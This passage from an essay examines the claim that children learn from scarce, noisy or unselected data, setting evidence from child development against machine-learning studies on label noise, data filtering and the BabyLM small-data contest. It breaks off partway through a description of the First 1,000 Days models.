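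### Why raw bits overstate what a child learns

Much of what the eyes send is repetition. A child who looks at a wall for a minute receives millions of bits, but the last second is almost the same as the first. Neighbouring cells in the retina also send overlapping information. Koch and colleagues treated the cells as independent when calculating their total, though they acknowledged that the cells are partly correlated. Text is much less repetitive, because writers leave out most of what a reader could see or guess.

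LeCun regards repetition as useful. A learner must see many objects fall to discover that objects fall, and a stream with no repeated structure would be noise. This is a good reason not to dismiss vision, but it doesn't show how much a learner gains from each repetition.

Zheng and Meister's figure of 10 bits a second is meant to count only the information people use. An expert typist copies about two words a second, which is 10 letters at five letters a word. Each letter carries only about one bit because the preceding text makes most letters easy to guess, so the typist takes in about 10 bits a second. A champion at solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded needs about 5.5 seconds to memorise a scrambled cube. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so the champion takes in 65 bits, or nearly 12 a second. At 10 bits a second, someone who lived for 100 years and never slept would acquire less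 than 4 gigabytes.

Zheng and Meister considered the objection that the brain might learn much more unconsciously. Their example is a famous experiment in which kittens grew up seeing only vertical stripes, which changed the wiring of their visual cortex. Ordinary surroundings contain lines at every angle across 180 degrees, but these kittens saw only a range of about 40 degrees. Learning this restriction perfectly would amount to

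log₂(180 ÷ 40) ≈ 2 bits.

However, a lesson can take far more data to learn than to write down. Suppose you want to know how often a bent coin lands heads, to within one percentage point. The answer takes about six bits to write down, but you would need around 10,000 tosses to find it. Likewise, a child might need a lot of visual experience to learn facts about the world that take few bits to write down.

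The result depends largely on the measure. By adulthood, a person has been awake for about 380 million seconds, so at 10 bits a second they could have taken in about 3.8 billion bits. A training set of 40 trillion tokens, at about four bits a token, contains 160 trillion bits, about 40,000 times as much. This measure restores almost all of the gap that LeCun's count removed. However, the comparison is unfair to people because it counts only what they use but everything the model reads.

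Dwarkesh gives a middle estimate, suggesting that a person's senses together provide tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. At 100 billion, that would be about 260 tokens for every waking second. His estimate is a guess, because there is no agreed way to turn sight into tokens, but it would still leave people with hundreds of times less data than a large model.

### People without sight or hearing

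People who never receive visual input provide better evidence of how much it matters. Byrnes roughly estimates that more than 99% of the sensory data reaching the brain is visual, and that sight and hearing together make up more than 99.5%. Yet he and Dwarkesh both point out that blind people are as generally intelligent as anyone else. Neither cites a study, but their basic claim is hardly controversial, since blind people do well in law, mathematics, programming and many other fields.

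Blind children learn much of the vocabulary of sight. The psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied a blind girl who, when they told her to "look up", reached up with her hands and kept her head still. She had worked out that "look" means to explore with whatever sense one uses for the purpose.

Deafblind people are a stronger test. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, began learning words spelled into her hand at six, and later earned a university degree. Her first 19 months may have helped, but other people who were deafblind from birth or very early life have also become highly educated.

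On Byrnes's estimate, a child without sight or hearing would receive less than 2 terabytes of sensory data by the age of 12. The physiologist Manfred Zimmermann put the rate for touch much higher, at about a tenth of the rate for the eyes, which would make the figure around 30 terabytes. Both figures are below the 80 terabytes of a large training set. Some people therefore become generally intelligent on fewer raw bytes than a language model receives, so the volume of sensory data cannot explain why people learn efficiently.

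Children may still need their senses to learn. Touch and movement can teach a child that objects are solid, that they stay where you leave them and that actions have effects. Blind children also grow up among people who describe what they see. Some contact with the world may be essential for learning what words mean, as Frank's second explanation of human efficiency suggests, but it need not involve hundreds of terabytes of data.

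Dwarkesh adds that deaf people who use sign language and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words and are still fully intelligent. This is true of deaf children with good access to language, usually because they see fluent signing from birth. They reach the main stages of language at about the same ages as hearing children. But more than nine in ten deaf children have hearing parents, most of whom do not know a sign language when the child is born. If hearing aids or implants do not give the child enough access to speech, the child can go years with almost no language.

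The harm can last for life. In 2002, Rachel Mayberry, Elizabeth Lock and Hena Kazmi compared deaf adults who had all started learning American Sign Language late in childhood. Some had learned to speak before they became deaf. The others had been born deaf and had little language of any kind before they learned to sign. Those who had learned to speak understood complex signed sentences much better, although both groups had signed for many years. The damage therefore came from missing a first language, since starting to sign late did much less harm to people who already had one.

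The effects go beyond grammar. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas studied deaf adults in Nicaragua who had helped create a new sign language and had few signs for thoughts and beliefs. These adults found it hard to predict what someone with a mistaken belief would do, which most hearing children can do by about five. Younger signers, who had learned a richer version of the language, did better. When the older group later learned more signs for mental states, their understanding of mistaken beliefs improved.

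By the age of five, a blind child has missed about 100 terabytes of visual data. A deaf child without access to language has missed about 23 million words, or about 15 megabytes at one bit per letter. The deaf child has missed millions of times less data but may suffer much greater harm to general reasoning. The word count leaves out a lot, since the deaf child also misses conversation and much of what other people know. Still, the comparison shows that data can matter for reasons that have little to do with volume. Timing matters too, because the late learners in Mayberry's study never caught up despite having years to make up the missing words.

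Language is so valuable partly because other people have already selected and summarised much of the information it conveys. "Don't eat those berries" teaches a child in a second what they would otherwise have to get ill to learn. This poses a problem for step 1, because the part of a child's input that seems most necessary is also the part that people have processed most.

### How much of the speech is defective

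Researchers who recorded people talking to children found much cleaner language than Chomsky described. His complaint about fragments and deviant expressions is the main source of the idea that children learn from noisy language. In 1977 Elissa Newport, Henry Gleitman and Lila Gleitman analysed the speech of 15 mothers to their young daughters. Only one of 1,500 utterances contained a disfluency such as a stumble or a false start. Many of the utterances were short, well-formed phrases instead of full sentences.

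These mothers asked many questions and gave many orders, even though plain statements have a simpler structure and would be the obvious place to begin. Their speech was therefore clean but not arranged to teach grammar, so it helps to consider how noisy the input is separately from how its sentences are selected.

The way American mothers talk to toddlers is not typical of all the speech that children hear. In the three small-scale societies above, most speech around a child is directed at someone else, and among the Shipibo-Konibo nearly half of the speech directed at the child comes from other children. But ordinary adult conversation is more grammatical than Chomsky implied. The linguist William Labov found that about three-quarters of everyday utterances were well formed by any standard. After allowing for normal shortening and for false starts that speakers corrected, he counted fewer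 than 2% as ungrammatical.

A few children do receive language full of errors, yet they learn very well. Simon, a deaf boy whom Jenny Singleton and Newport described in 2004, learned American Sign Language from his deaf parents, who had learned it only in their teens and made frequent mistakes. He had no other regular source. In tests of verbs of motion, his parents used the correct movements only about 70% of the time. At seven, Simon used them correctly nearly 90% of the time, about as often as children whose parents had signed from birth.

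Simon seems to have taken the form his parents used most often and treated it as the rule. This works only if the correct form is common enough. He did less well with handshapes, where his parents were much less consistent. Simon is also only one child, so the finding needed a test in which researchers controlled the errors.

Carla Hudson Kam and Newport ran such tests with invented languages. In one, a small word like "the" appeared at random with 60% of nouns. Adults who learned the language also used the word at random, about as often as they had heard it. Most children aged five to seven made up a consistent rule instead, such as always or never using the word.

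In a later experiment, the main word still appeared 60% of the time, but as many as 16 different words replaced it in the rest. Adults now used the main word nearly 90% of the time. Like children, they began to make the language more regular once the irregularities became too complicated to remember. Newport has long argued that limited memory helps children learn because they keep the common patterns and lose the exceptions. If so, a general limitation of young minds helps protect them from noisy input, and no specialised grammar system is needed to explain this.

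The claim about noise is therefore the weakest part of step 1. Most children hear language with few errors, and those who hear more can often correct for them. Simon's case supports the smaller claim that children have a useful bias towards regular rules. But a bias that helps with occasional noisy input cannot explain why ordinary children, whose input is fairly clean, need so much less input than machines.

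### Who chooses what a child learns from

Children also select some of their input themselves. The psychologist Chen Yu puts lightweight eye-tracking cameras on toddlers and their parents, who play in a laboratory built like a small flat. According to Oppenheimer (2026), in *Baby Geniuses*, Yu first tried the method on his own children and found that they often couldn't see what he was pointing at. In a later study of parents and toddlers looking at a picture book together, the children's pointing did more than their parents' to focus attention and make clear what a word meant, and children learned words more efficiently when they led.

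In the Denver recordings, adults did not talk more as children grew, but the number of conversational exchanges rose from about 240 a day at six months to about 550 at two years. A two-year-old therefore hears more replies to what they have just said than a baby does.

Children also seek out information by asking questions and experimenting. Michelle Chouinard analysed recordings of four young children and found that they asked roughly 76 information-seeking questions per hour of conversation with adults. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has long compared children to scientists who experiment on the world, and her work with Emily Liquin shows how experimenting can help them learn. In a 2022 game, players had to try blocks to find out which earned a reward and which carried a penalty. Adults quickly began avoiding anything similar to a block that had penalised them, so they often never discovered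 that their rule was too broad. Children between four and seven tried more blocks and incurred more penalties, but were more likely to find the true rule.

The game of Twenty Questions shows how much it can help to choose what information to get. Suppose the answer is one of about a million (2²⁰) possibilities. A player whose every question rules out half of the remaining possibilities needs 20 questions. A player who is told whether randomly picked possibilities are correct, one at a time and without repeats, needs about half a million on average. Both players get accurate information, but the
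second needs about 25,000 times as many answers. Toddlers choose their questions much less well, but asking rather than only listening could still explain part of the data gap.

According to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots* (2025), a person learning at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years to learn a language. The psychologist Caroline Rowland and her colleagues attribute the difference to how children learn rather than how much information they get, and emphasise that children actively seek out experiences with their whole bodies. Their framework is a plausible explanation of the evidence, but nobody has measured how much of the difference active learning accounts for. Tseltal infants learned words while spending most of the day on their mothers' backs, which is evidence against the strongest version of this explanation.

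If children learn efficiently because they point at the right things and ask good questions, the difference lies in the learner, which partly supports step 3. But children would then also be choosing some of their input, whereas step 1 suggests that they learn from whatever happens to arrive.

Older children receive a lot of material that other people have selected for them. Thirteen years of school, with 180 six-hour days a year, come to about 14,000 hours. Teachers and textbook writers arrange lessons from easy to hard, set exercises and correct the answers, which is much like what AI companies pay experts to do. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 142 estimates from studies of more than 600,000 people and found that an extra year of education raised intelligence test scores by about one to five points. The studies used methods designed to separate the effect of school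 from the tendency of cleverer children to stay there longer, such as comparing people who went to school before and after a country raised its leaving age.

A gain of a few points per year of schooling is substantial, though it might partly reflect practice at the kinds of problems on the tests. For most of history hardly anyone went to school, so schooling is clearly not the source of people's general intelligence. It matters more for abilities that people often expect of AGI, such as engineering and medicine. Nobody becomes an engineer or a doctor through everyday experience alone, so a fair comparison with a machine that does such work has to include the years the human expert spent studying selected material.

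Everyday input might be called poor because it is scarce, noisy or unselected. The claim that it is scarce is largely true, but mainly for language. An adult has met about 100,000 times fewer words than a large model, and evidence from blind and deafblind people suggests that raw sensory data cannot compensate for this. The claim that the input is noisy is mostly false, and the claim that it is unselected is at best half true. A supporter of the argument can therefore still ask how people learn so much from so few words, but cannot assume that the data are bad.

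## What poor data does to machine learners

The main evidence for step 2 is that AI companies spend heavily on cleaning and selecting data. But they might do so because clean data make training cheaper, even if a machine could learn from worse data. Researchers have tested whether machines can learn from bad data by deliberately training them on it. The results depend largely on whether the errors in the data are independent or shared.

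### Why some errors cancel out

Suppose 25 teachers answer a yes-or-no question. Each is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A pupil who goes with the majority is right whenever at least 13 teachers are:

P(majority right) = sum from k = 13 to 25 of C(25, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(25−k) ≈ 0.85

Here C(25, k) is the number of ways to choose which k teachers are right. The pupil is right about 85% of the time, more often than any of the teachers, without knowing which of them to trust. With 101 teachers, this rises to about 98%. But if all the teachers make the same mistakes, the pupil is right only 60% of the time, no more often than a single teacher.

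Real teachers are usually somewhere in between. Suppose each gets 70% of ordinary questions right but only 30% of those involving a popular misconception, which make up a quarter of the total. Every teacher still averages 60%. The majority answer is nearly always right on the ordinary questions and nearly always wrong on the others, so the pupil scores about 74%. A million teachers would raise this only to 75%.

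*Odds Law* (2026) proves the general result: with enough voters, the majority goes wrong exactly as often as the circumstances make a typical voter more likely to be wrong than right. It also gives a formula for how many independent voters a group is worth, judged by how steady its share of correct votes is:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × γ)

γ is the correlation between two voters' correctness, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. In the example with misconceptions, γ is 0.125. The 25 teachers are therefore worth about six independent ones, and no number of such teachers could be worth more than eight.

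Language models are themselves teachers of this kind. When the models tested in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

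### Wrong labels

Image classifiers, which learn from pictures labelled with what they show, gave early evidence that neural networks can benefit from this cancelling. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) took correctly labelled pictures of handwritten digits and added up to 100 randomly labelled examples for each one. A network trained on this mixture still read 91% of new digits correctly.

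A random label is right one time in ten, so each picture had on average about 11 correct labels and 10 for each wrong digit. For any single picture, a wrong digit would often get more labels than the correct one by chance. The network could succeed only by pooling what it learned from many similar pictures. On a harder set of small photographs, a larger network scored 85% with ten random labels for each correct one.

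Networks did about as well when some wrong labels were much more common than others, provided that the right label remained the most common by at least a small margin. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that, with evenly spread errors and unlimited data, suitable networks reach the best possible accuracy as long as the share of wrong labels is below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of possible labels. For ten digits the limit is 90%, and in the most extreme test by Rolnick and colleagues about 89% of the labels were wrong.

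However, the network needed more data to tolerate more noise. With ten random labels for each correct one, it needed about 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy. With 50, it needed about 10,000, which raised the total number of labels from 22,000 to 510,000. A network can therefore make up for noise if it has plenty of data, but a child doesn't have that much.

### Playing better than the teachers

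Each token in a language model's training text serves as the label for the text before it, so errors can cancel here too. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, showed this by training small transformers on written records of online chess games. The models never saw a board or the rules, and learned only to predict how each record continued. Three models trained on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively.

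Each model then played 300 games against a chess program set to three different strengths. When they picked the moves they gave the highest probability, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 played at a rating of about 1500. A player rated 1500 would score, on average, about 95% of the points against one rated 1000.

Suppose 40% of players find the best move in a position and the other 60% are divided equally among six blunders. A model that picks each move as often as the players do will find the best move 40% of the time, but one that always picks the most likely move will find it every time, because only 10% of players make any given blunder. Zhang and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, a model can beat the best player in its data only if it favours the most likely moves instead of copying the proportions. In practice, most of the improvement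 came from a few positions where doing so helped a lot.

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. The researchers suggest that a weak player is like a better player who makes random mistakes, whereas players near 1500 resemble one another more, so a vote among them would correct fewer mistakes. As they expected, stronger players' moves in the data were less varied. They caution that removing other people's errors is different from finding solutions that no human expert could.

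In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on short texts about fictional people and places, written by simulated sources that held some false beliefs. When the sources' errors were independent, a model trained on 100 sources, each right about only 20% of the facts, answered over 80% of questions correctly.

When sources share misconceptions, a vote among them is no longer reliable, but a model can still do better than its sources if people write mostly about what they know. Lawyers, for example, write more about law than other people do. In the experiments, a model trained on sources who each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts could reach near-perfect accuracy, as long as there were enough sources and they mostly kept to their own subjects.

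The hardest test used questions that required combining two facts from different sources. The model got 34% right, and over 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies. These experiments explain how a model trained on fallible writers can outperform any of them. But they used chess and invented facts. In ordinary text, it is much harder to measure how far people's errors are shared, which is the condition that matters most.

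### Training on the unfiltered web

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) tested step 2 more directly. Developers usually discard most of Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, before training on it. The researchers took a random sample of about 670 million tokens and made five filtered versions. The mildest filter kept about half of the text and the strictest kept 2.1%.

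The smallest models did better with most of the five filtered versions than with the unfiltered sample. But models with at least 330 million parameters did best with the unfiltered sample, provided that training repeated the text enough times. Along with the rubbish, the filters had removed some useful text that a large enough model could learn from.

The researchers then made the data worse by adding strings of random letters in one test and extra web pages with all their words in random order in another. Small models did worse in both tests. The random letters did less damage as models grew, and the larger models did better with most of the mixtures that included scrambled pages. A scrambled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" near "Paris". The researchers think a large network has room to process junk separately from the rest of the data, and they show that this happens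 in a simple mathematical model.

They expect false statements that look like true ones to be an exception. A model that reads often enough that Copenhagen is the capital of France will probably learn it. To see how common this problem might be, they had a language model check web pages related to exam questions in four subjects, including astronomy and genetics. Pages that supported the correct answer outnumbered those that contradicted it by more than ten to one. If that is typical, the right answer is usually the most common one on the web, which is the condition Rolnick and colleagues found for labels. That might change as language models write more of the web, because their mistakes are so alike. Mohri and colleagues say it is unclear whether such text will be harmful.

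Mohri and colleagues estimate that, for an archive of 240 trillion tokens, training on unfiltered text would begin to beat training on one standard filtered version at around 10³⁰ operations. That is about 2,000 times as much computation as they estimate for the largest pretraining runs so far. The 10³⁰ figure is a long extrapolation from small experiments.

With realistic amounts of computation, filtering still helps. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports clear improvements on eight common tasks for models trained on 172 billion tokens of filtered web text. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that several passes over a small, high-quality collection of German text worked better than one pass over a larger, less filtered one. This is consistent with the results for unfiltered text, which did better only when large models trained on it many times. The evidence suggests that cleaning mainly saves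 computation, which is a much weaker claim than step 2.

### When junk does lasting damage

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*. They took four finished language models and further trained some versions of each on junk posts from Twitter (now X) and others on an equal amount of better posts. They then gave every version the same short training in following instructions.

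The researchers defined junk in two ways. By the popularity measure, junk posts were shorter than 30 tokens and had more than 500 likes, reposts and replies, while the better posts were longer than 100 tokens and had none. For the quality measure, they used a language model to pick out posts with superficial topics or attention-seeking language as junk. The table gives scores out of 100 for one of the models, Llama 3 8B, on science questions answered with step-by-step reasoning and on finding the most common words in a long text.

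| Share of junk | Reasoning (popularity) | Reasoning (quality) | Long text (popularity) | Long text (quality) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training on posts | 77.2 | 77.2 | 91.8 | 91.8 |
| 0% | 72.1 | 76.6 | 83.7 | 96.8 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 77.6 | 83.3 | 96.0 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 77.3 | 61.8 | 97.3 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 77.6 | 62.7 | 94.7 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 67.7 | 52.3 | 68.2 |

Junk clearly did harm. But by the quality measure, nearly all of the damage disappeared once a fifth of the posts were good. The popularity measure is harder to interpret because it compares short posts with long ones. A model that has just read thousands of very short texts may have learned to give short answers. In most of its wrong answers, the model had skipped the reasoning, and it made far fewer of these mistakes when feedback from a stronger model identified them. Brevity probably doesn't explain all of the harm, though,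 because popular posts also did more harm than unpopular ones when the researchers ignored length.

The damage was hard to repair. After further training in following instructions, on nearly five times as many tokens as the junk, the model's reasoning score was still 17 points below its original level.

Each model was further trained on only about 1.2 million tokens of junk posts, roughly as much language as a toddler hears in ten weeks. Llama 3 had already trained on about 15 trillion tokens, more than 10 million times as many. The posts did so much harm because they came last and were all of one kind, so their faults could not cancel out. The study is good evidence that developers should be careful about what they add to a finished model. It provides little evidence about whether a model could learn from data in which junk is mixed with everything else, as in a child's experience or a crawl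 of the web.

Some bad data can be useful. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. As the share of 4chan text rose, the models produced more toxic text but also became easier to correct through steering. This technique finds the pattern of activity in a network that represents a concept and weakens or strengthens it while the model writes.

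With mild steering, the model trained only on clean text scored 36 out of 100 for toxicity on one test, while a model that got 10% of its training data from 4chan scored 16. The two were almost equally good at predicting ordinary text. A model that has seen plenty of abuse seems to represent it more distinctly, so developers can suppress it without disturbing much else. The benefit began to shrink when the share of 4chan data rose above 10%. The finding applies to small models and one kind of bad data, but it is another reason to doubt that cleaner data are always better.

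### How much better data have helped

Better data have contributed a lot to progress, which may seem odd if machines can tolerate poor data. In September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel and Han published an experiment that measured this contribution. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public recipe for building and training a model, and a public collection of text. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The first collection had about 9 billion tokens from web pages recommended on Reddit, while the last was far larger and had more sophisticated filtering.

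They trained models on every combination of recipe and text, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text let a model reach the same score with a twelfth of the computation, a 12.0-fold gain in compute efficiency. Replacing the recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain. Making both changes gave only about a 15-fold gain, well below the 44-fold expected from multiplying the two, so the gains overlap.

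This is strong evidence that better data help small models, but much weaker evidence about frontier systems. The experiment's largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, about 50 million times fewer than the largest pretraining runs. Patel and Han expect data quality to matter less for larger models, which have capacity to spare, and the results on unfiltered text fit that view. They also think the main benefit of better recipes was to make very large training runs possible, which a small experiment cannot measure. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses many such improvements, which do little or nothing for a small model but help a large one a great deal.

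Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress might be due to better data, but that much of the measured gain might come from a few changes that work best at large scale. Both could be partly true, and their relative importance could easily be different at the frontier.

The experiment also covers only pretraining on public text. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 predicted text about equally well after pretraining but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of general capability, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. Progress in pretraining has also changed since the period Patel and Han studied. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the prediction error of OpenAI's models has fallen about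 seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. How much of this came from better data cannot be determined from the error figures alone.

### Noise or quantity?

Step 2's claim that machines need clean data is mostly false. Networks can learn from data full of errors if the right answer is the most common one, but they fail when the errors are consistent. People seem to learn similarly. Simon, the deaf boy who signed more consistently than his parents, apparently adopted the form they used most often, much as the chess models picked the most likely move.

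Noise could still help explain the data gap, because a learner needs more data to average out more errors. In the example of the teachers, if each teacher is right 90% of the time, the majority of about five independent answers is right 99% of the time. If each is right only 60% of the time, it takes more than 130 answers to reach 99%. So if web text were much noisier than the speech children hear, machines might need more data for that reason alone.

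Patel and Han's results suggest that this explains very little of the gap. When developers balance model size and data in the usual way, the number of tokens grows roughly as the square root of the computation. A 12-fold reduction in computation therefore corresponds to about a 3.5-fold reduction in tokens, even with every improvement in public text over six years included. The gap is around 100,000-fold. Leading developers already filter their text heavily and still use trillions of tokens.

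Supporters of the argument should therefore drop the claim about clean data and rely on the claim about quantity. Machines that do adult work have so far needed enormous amounts of data, clean or not. Researchers can find out whether that much is necessary by training machines on as little data as a child gets.

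## Machines trained on a child's share of experience

Step 3 of the argument is that the difference between children and machines lies in the learner. Researchers can test this by giving a machine roughly as much experience as a child gets and looking at what it fails to learn. A machine that learned everything a child does would refute step 3 and suggest that AI companies use far more data than they need. A machine that learned less would support step 3, provided that its data contained what children learn from.

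### The BabyLM challenge

The largest such test is BabyLM, a yearly contest that began in 2023. Entrants train a language model from scratch on at most 100 million words or at most 10 million. A child has encountered about 100 million words by age 13, and the average child in the Denver recordings had heard 10 million soon after turning two. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, by Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), lists the contents of the larger collection that the organisers supply: 29 million words from recorded conversations with children, 26 million from children's books, 20 million from film subtitles, 15 million from a simplified Wikipedia, and the rest from adult conversation. Entrants may use other text instead.

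The best-known test in the contest, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "The dogs near the gate are barking" and "The dogs near the gate is barking". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. Other tests cover everyday knowledge (EWoK), whether made-up things inherit the properties of their category (COMPS), and what is in a box after someone moves objects around (entity tracking). Since 2025 the organisers have also scored how closely the models resemble people, for example whether they learn words in the same order as children.

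The winning entries have mostly changed what the network learns to predict or how its layers connect. The best design in 2023 learned how much each layer should draw on every earlier one. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, learned both to predict the next token, as chatbots do, and to fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides, as Google's BERT does. In 2025 the model with the best language scores in the 10-million-word contest was trained to concentrate on the hidden words it found hardest to predict. The best language scores in the 100-million-word contest came from a diffusion model, which learns to restore text with varying amounts of it hidden. None of these changes builds in knowledge of nouns, verbs or sentence structure.

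Progress has slowed since GPT-BERT. When the organisers retrained it under the 2025 rules, its best version averaged 63.0 on the language tests in the larger contest, while the new winner averaged 58.4. In the smaller contest, the winner beat GPT-BERT by one point. The 2025 rules also introduced a limit of ten passes over the text, and entrants had done better with more passes the year before. With 10 million words, GPT-BERT scored 81% on BLiMP in 2024, but the version in the 2026 contest scored about 72%. The two versions were trained on different text, so the limit on passes may explain only part of the drop.

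### How close the small models come to people

The table combines results that Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon collected in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) with scores from two entries, *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) and *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026).

| Test | Model | Words of training text | Score from guessing | Model's score |
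|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common grammar (BLiMP) | GPT-BERT, 2024 | 100 million | 50% | 86% |
| Common grammar (BLiMP) | GPT-BERT, 2024 | 10 million | 50% | 81% |
| Rarer grammar (PoSH-Bench) | GPT-2 | 10 million | 50% | 65% |
| Everyday knowledge (EWoK) | Best 2026 entry | 100 million | 50% | 60% |
| Inherited properties (COMPS) | Official GPT-2, 2026 | 10 million | 50% | 52% |
| Contents of boxes (entity tracking) | Official GPT-2, 2026 | 10 million | 20% | 19% |

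The best small models come close to individual people, who choose the expected sentence in BLiMP nearly 90% of the time. Some also match a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, which was trained on trillions of tokens. Learning common grammar therefore seems to take very little data, even for a fairly ordinary neural network. The small models do much worse on nearly everything else. They score well below both people and Llama on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, even after extra training on each task. Another study found that models trained on 100 million words are far behind children at noticing when a speaker is being unhelpful or irrelevant.

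They also have trouble with the sentences that started the debate about the poverty of the stimulus. To turn "The boy who is smiling can swim" into a question, a speaker has to move "can", from the main clause, rather than "is", which comes first. Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-2 did hardly better than chance on questions like this, whether it was trained on 10 million or 50 million words and regardless of the kind of text. In another experiment, networks trained on nearly 10 million words of conversation with children failed to learn this clause-based rule. Children have adult-like grammar by about five, after hearing perhaps 50 million words.

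Wilcox (2025) and fellow organisers of the contest say the 2023 round demonstrated that models can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-sized dataset, though not yet by means plausible for a child. Bazin and colleagues dispute the stronger claim that language models have refuted Chomsky, because no model trained on 100 million words or fewer consistently performs at human level on these grammar tests. They add that this does not show that learning grammar requires innate knowledge of language, only that current models don't disprove it.

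The test may overstate or understate what a network can learn from so little text. A third of the 2024 winner's training text came from Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks and stories written by a much larger language model. That model was trained on far more than 100 million words, and the winner may have benefited indirectly from that training. But BabyLM entrants usually train networks with fewer than about 300 million parameters, which may learn less from the same text than a well-regularised larger network would. Charpentier and colleagues found no strong relationship between computation and score in the two text contests, which is some evidence that training for longer or with a bigger network is not enough.

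### Simpler lessons, pictures and a teacher

BabyLM has also tested several popular explanations for children's success, including that children start with easy material. Entrants have ordered their text by sentence length, variety of vocabulary and grammatical complexity, but these curricula have not consistently helped. Entrants got better results by choosing the next examples according to how much they changed the model's predictions. This is closer to how a child's attention works than to a parent planning lessons.

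Speech to children was not especially good training data either. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of it got the same BLiMP score as models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia. In a different comparison, text that was mostly speech gave better results than Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues see no consistent pattern, and suggest that children may be sensitive to something transcripts leave out, such as who is talking.

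Adding pictures has been disappointing. BabyLM's organisers offered a collection in which half of the words accompanied images, but in 2024 no entry beat the baselines, the reference models that the organisers trained. In 2025 the two baselines trained with pictures averaged 54.7 and 55.8 on the language tests, against 55.4 for a GPT-2 trained only on text, and the single entry scored 49.0. Charpentier and colleagues suspect that the ready-made image data they supplied held entrants back. For 2026, BabyLM dropped the separate contest for models with pictures and let entrants use images in the main ones.

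The 2025 contest also let models learn from a teacher. In the winning entry, a small model continued stories and was trained by reinforcement learning, with Llama's grades for coherence, readability and creativity as the reward. The model averaged 54.4, slightly less than the GPT-2 that only read text. The organisers conceded that interaction was not yet as effective as ordinary pretraining. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, another 2025 paper, reached a similarly negative conclusion about reinforcement learning inspired by child development. But grading a finished story is a poor imitation of how a parent responds to a child, for example by saying "dog" when a toddler points at one.

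### One child's view of the world

A 2024 study from New York University got better results from pictures by using a child's own experience. Wai Keen Vong and colleagues used recordings from a head-mounted camera that a boy called Sam wore from time to time between the ages of 6 and 25 months. According to *A camera-wearing baby taught an AI to learn words*, they had 61 hours of footage, about 1% of Sam's waking hours in that period.

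The researchers divided the footage into about 600,000 still frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances. One network turned each frame into a list of numbers, and another did the same for each utterance. Training adjusted both networks so that a frame and an utterance from the same moment got similar lists, while those from different moments got different ones. If people often say "ball" when a ball is in view, the lists for the word and for images of balls gradually become more alike. The networks had no built-in knowledge that the world contains objects, or that words usually refer to them.

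In the main test, the model had to match a word to one of four pictures. It was right 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, according to Popular Science's *How a baby with a headcam taught AI to learn words*. CLIP, which had learned from 400 million captioned pictures, scored only 67% on the same blurry, badly framed images. The first model's score fell to about 35% on clean pictures of objects that Sam's camera had not recorded.

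This is good evidence against the claim that a learner needs built-in concepts to connect any words with things, but much weaker evidence about how children learn. The test covered only 22 common kinds of thing, the networks went over the footage many times, and a person had already done the difficult work of transcribing the speech Sam heard in noisy surroundings. A two-year-old is also much more reliable than this model at using a new word for an object unlike any they have seen before.

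### The First 1,000 Days

Princeton researchers have since recorded children's lives far more completely. *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project* (Raviv, Hasenfratz and colleagues, 2026) describes how they put cameras and microphones in 15 American homes with 17 infants. The equipment ran for 12 to 14 hours a day over a median of 944 days and produced about 1.18 million hours of recordings. The researchers deleted 297 hours at families' request.

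The group then used eight of the children's recordings to train eight separate models, one per child. Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026) present the models in *The Richness of Experience*, and the study appeared in *Science* that autumn, according to the Russian science site N+1 (Кузнецова–Фантони, 2026, *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев*). Each model begins with random parameters and no knowledge of sounds or words. It has three parts:

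1. An encoder cuts speech into slices of 20 milliseconds and learns to sort them into 512 kinds. Nobody tells it what the kinds should be.
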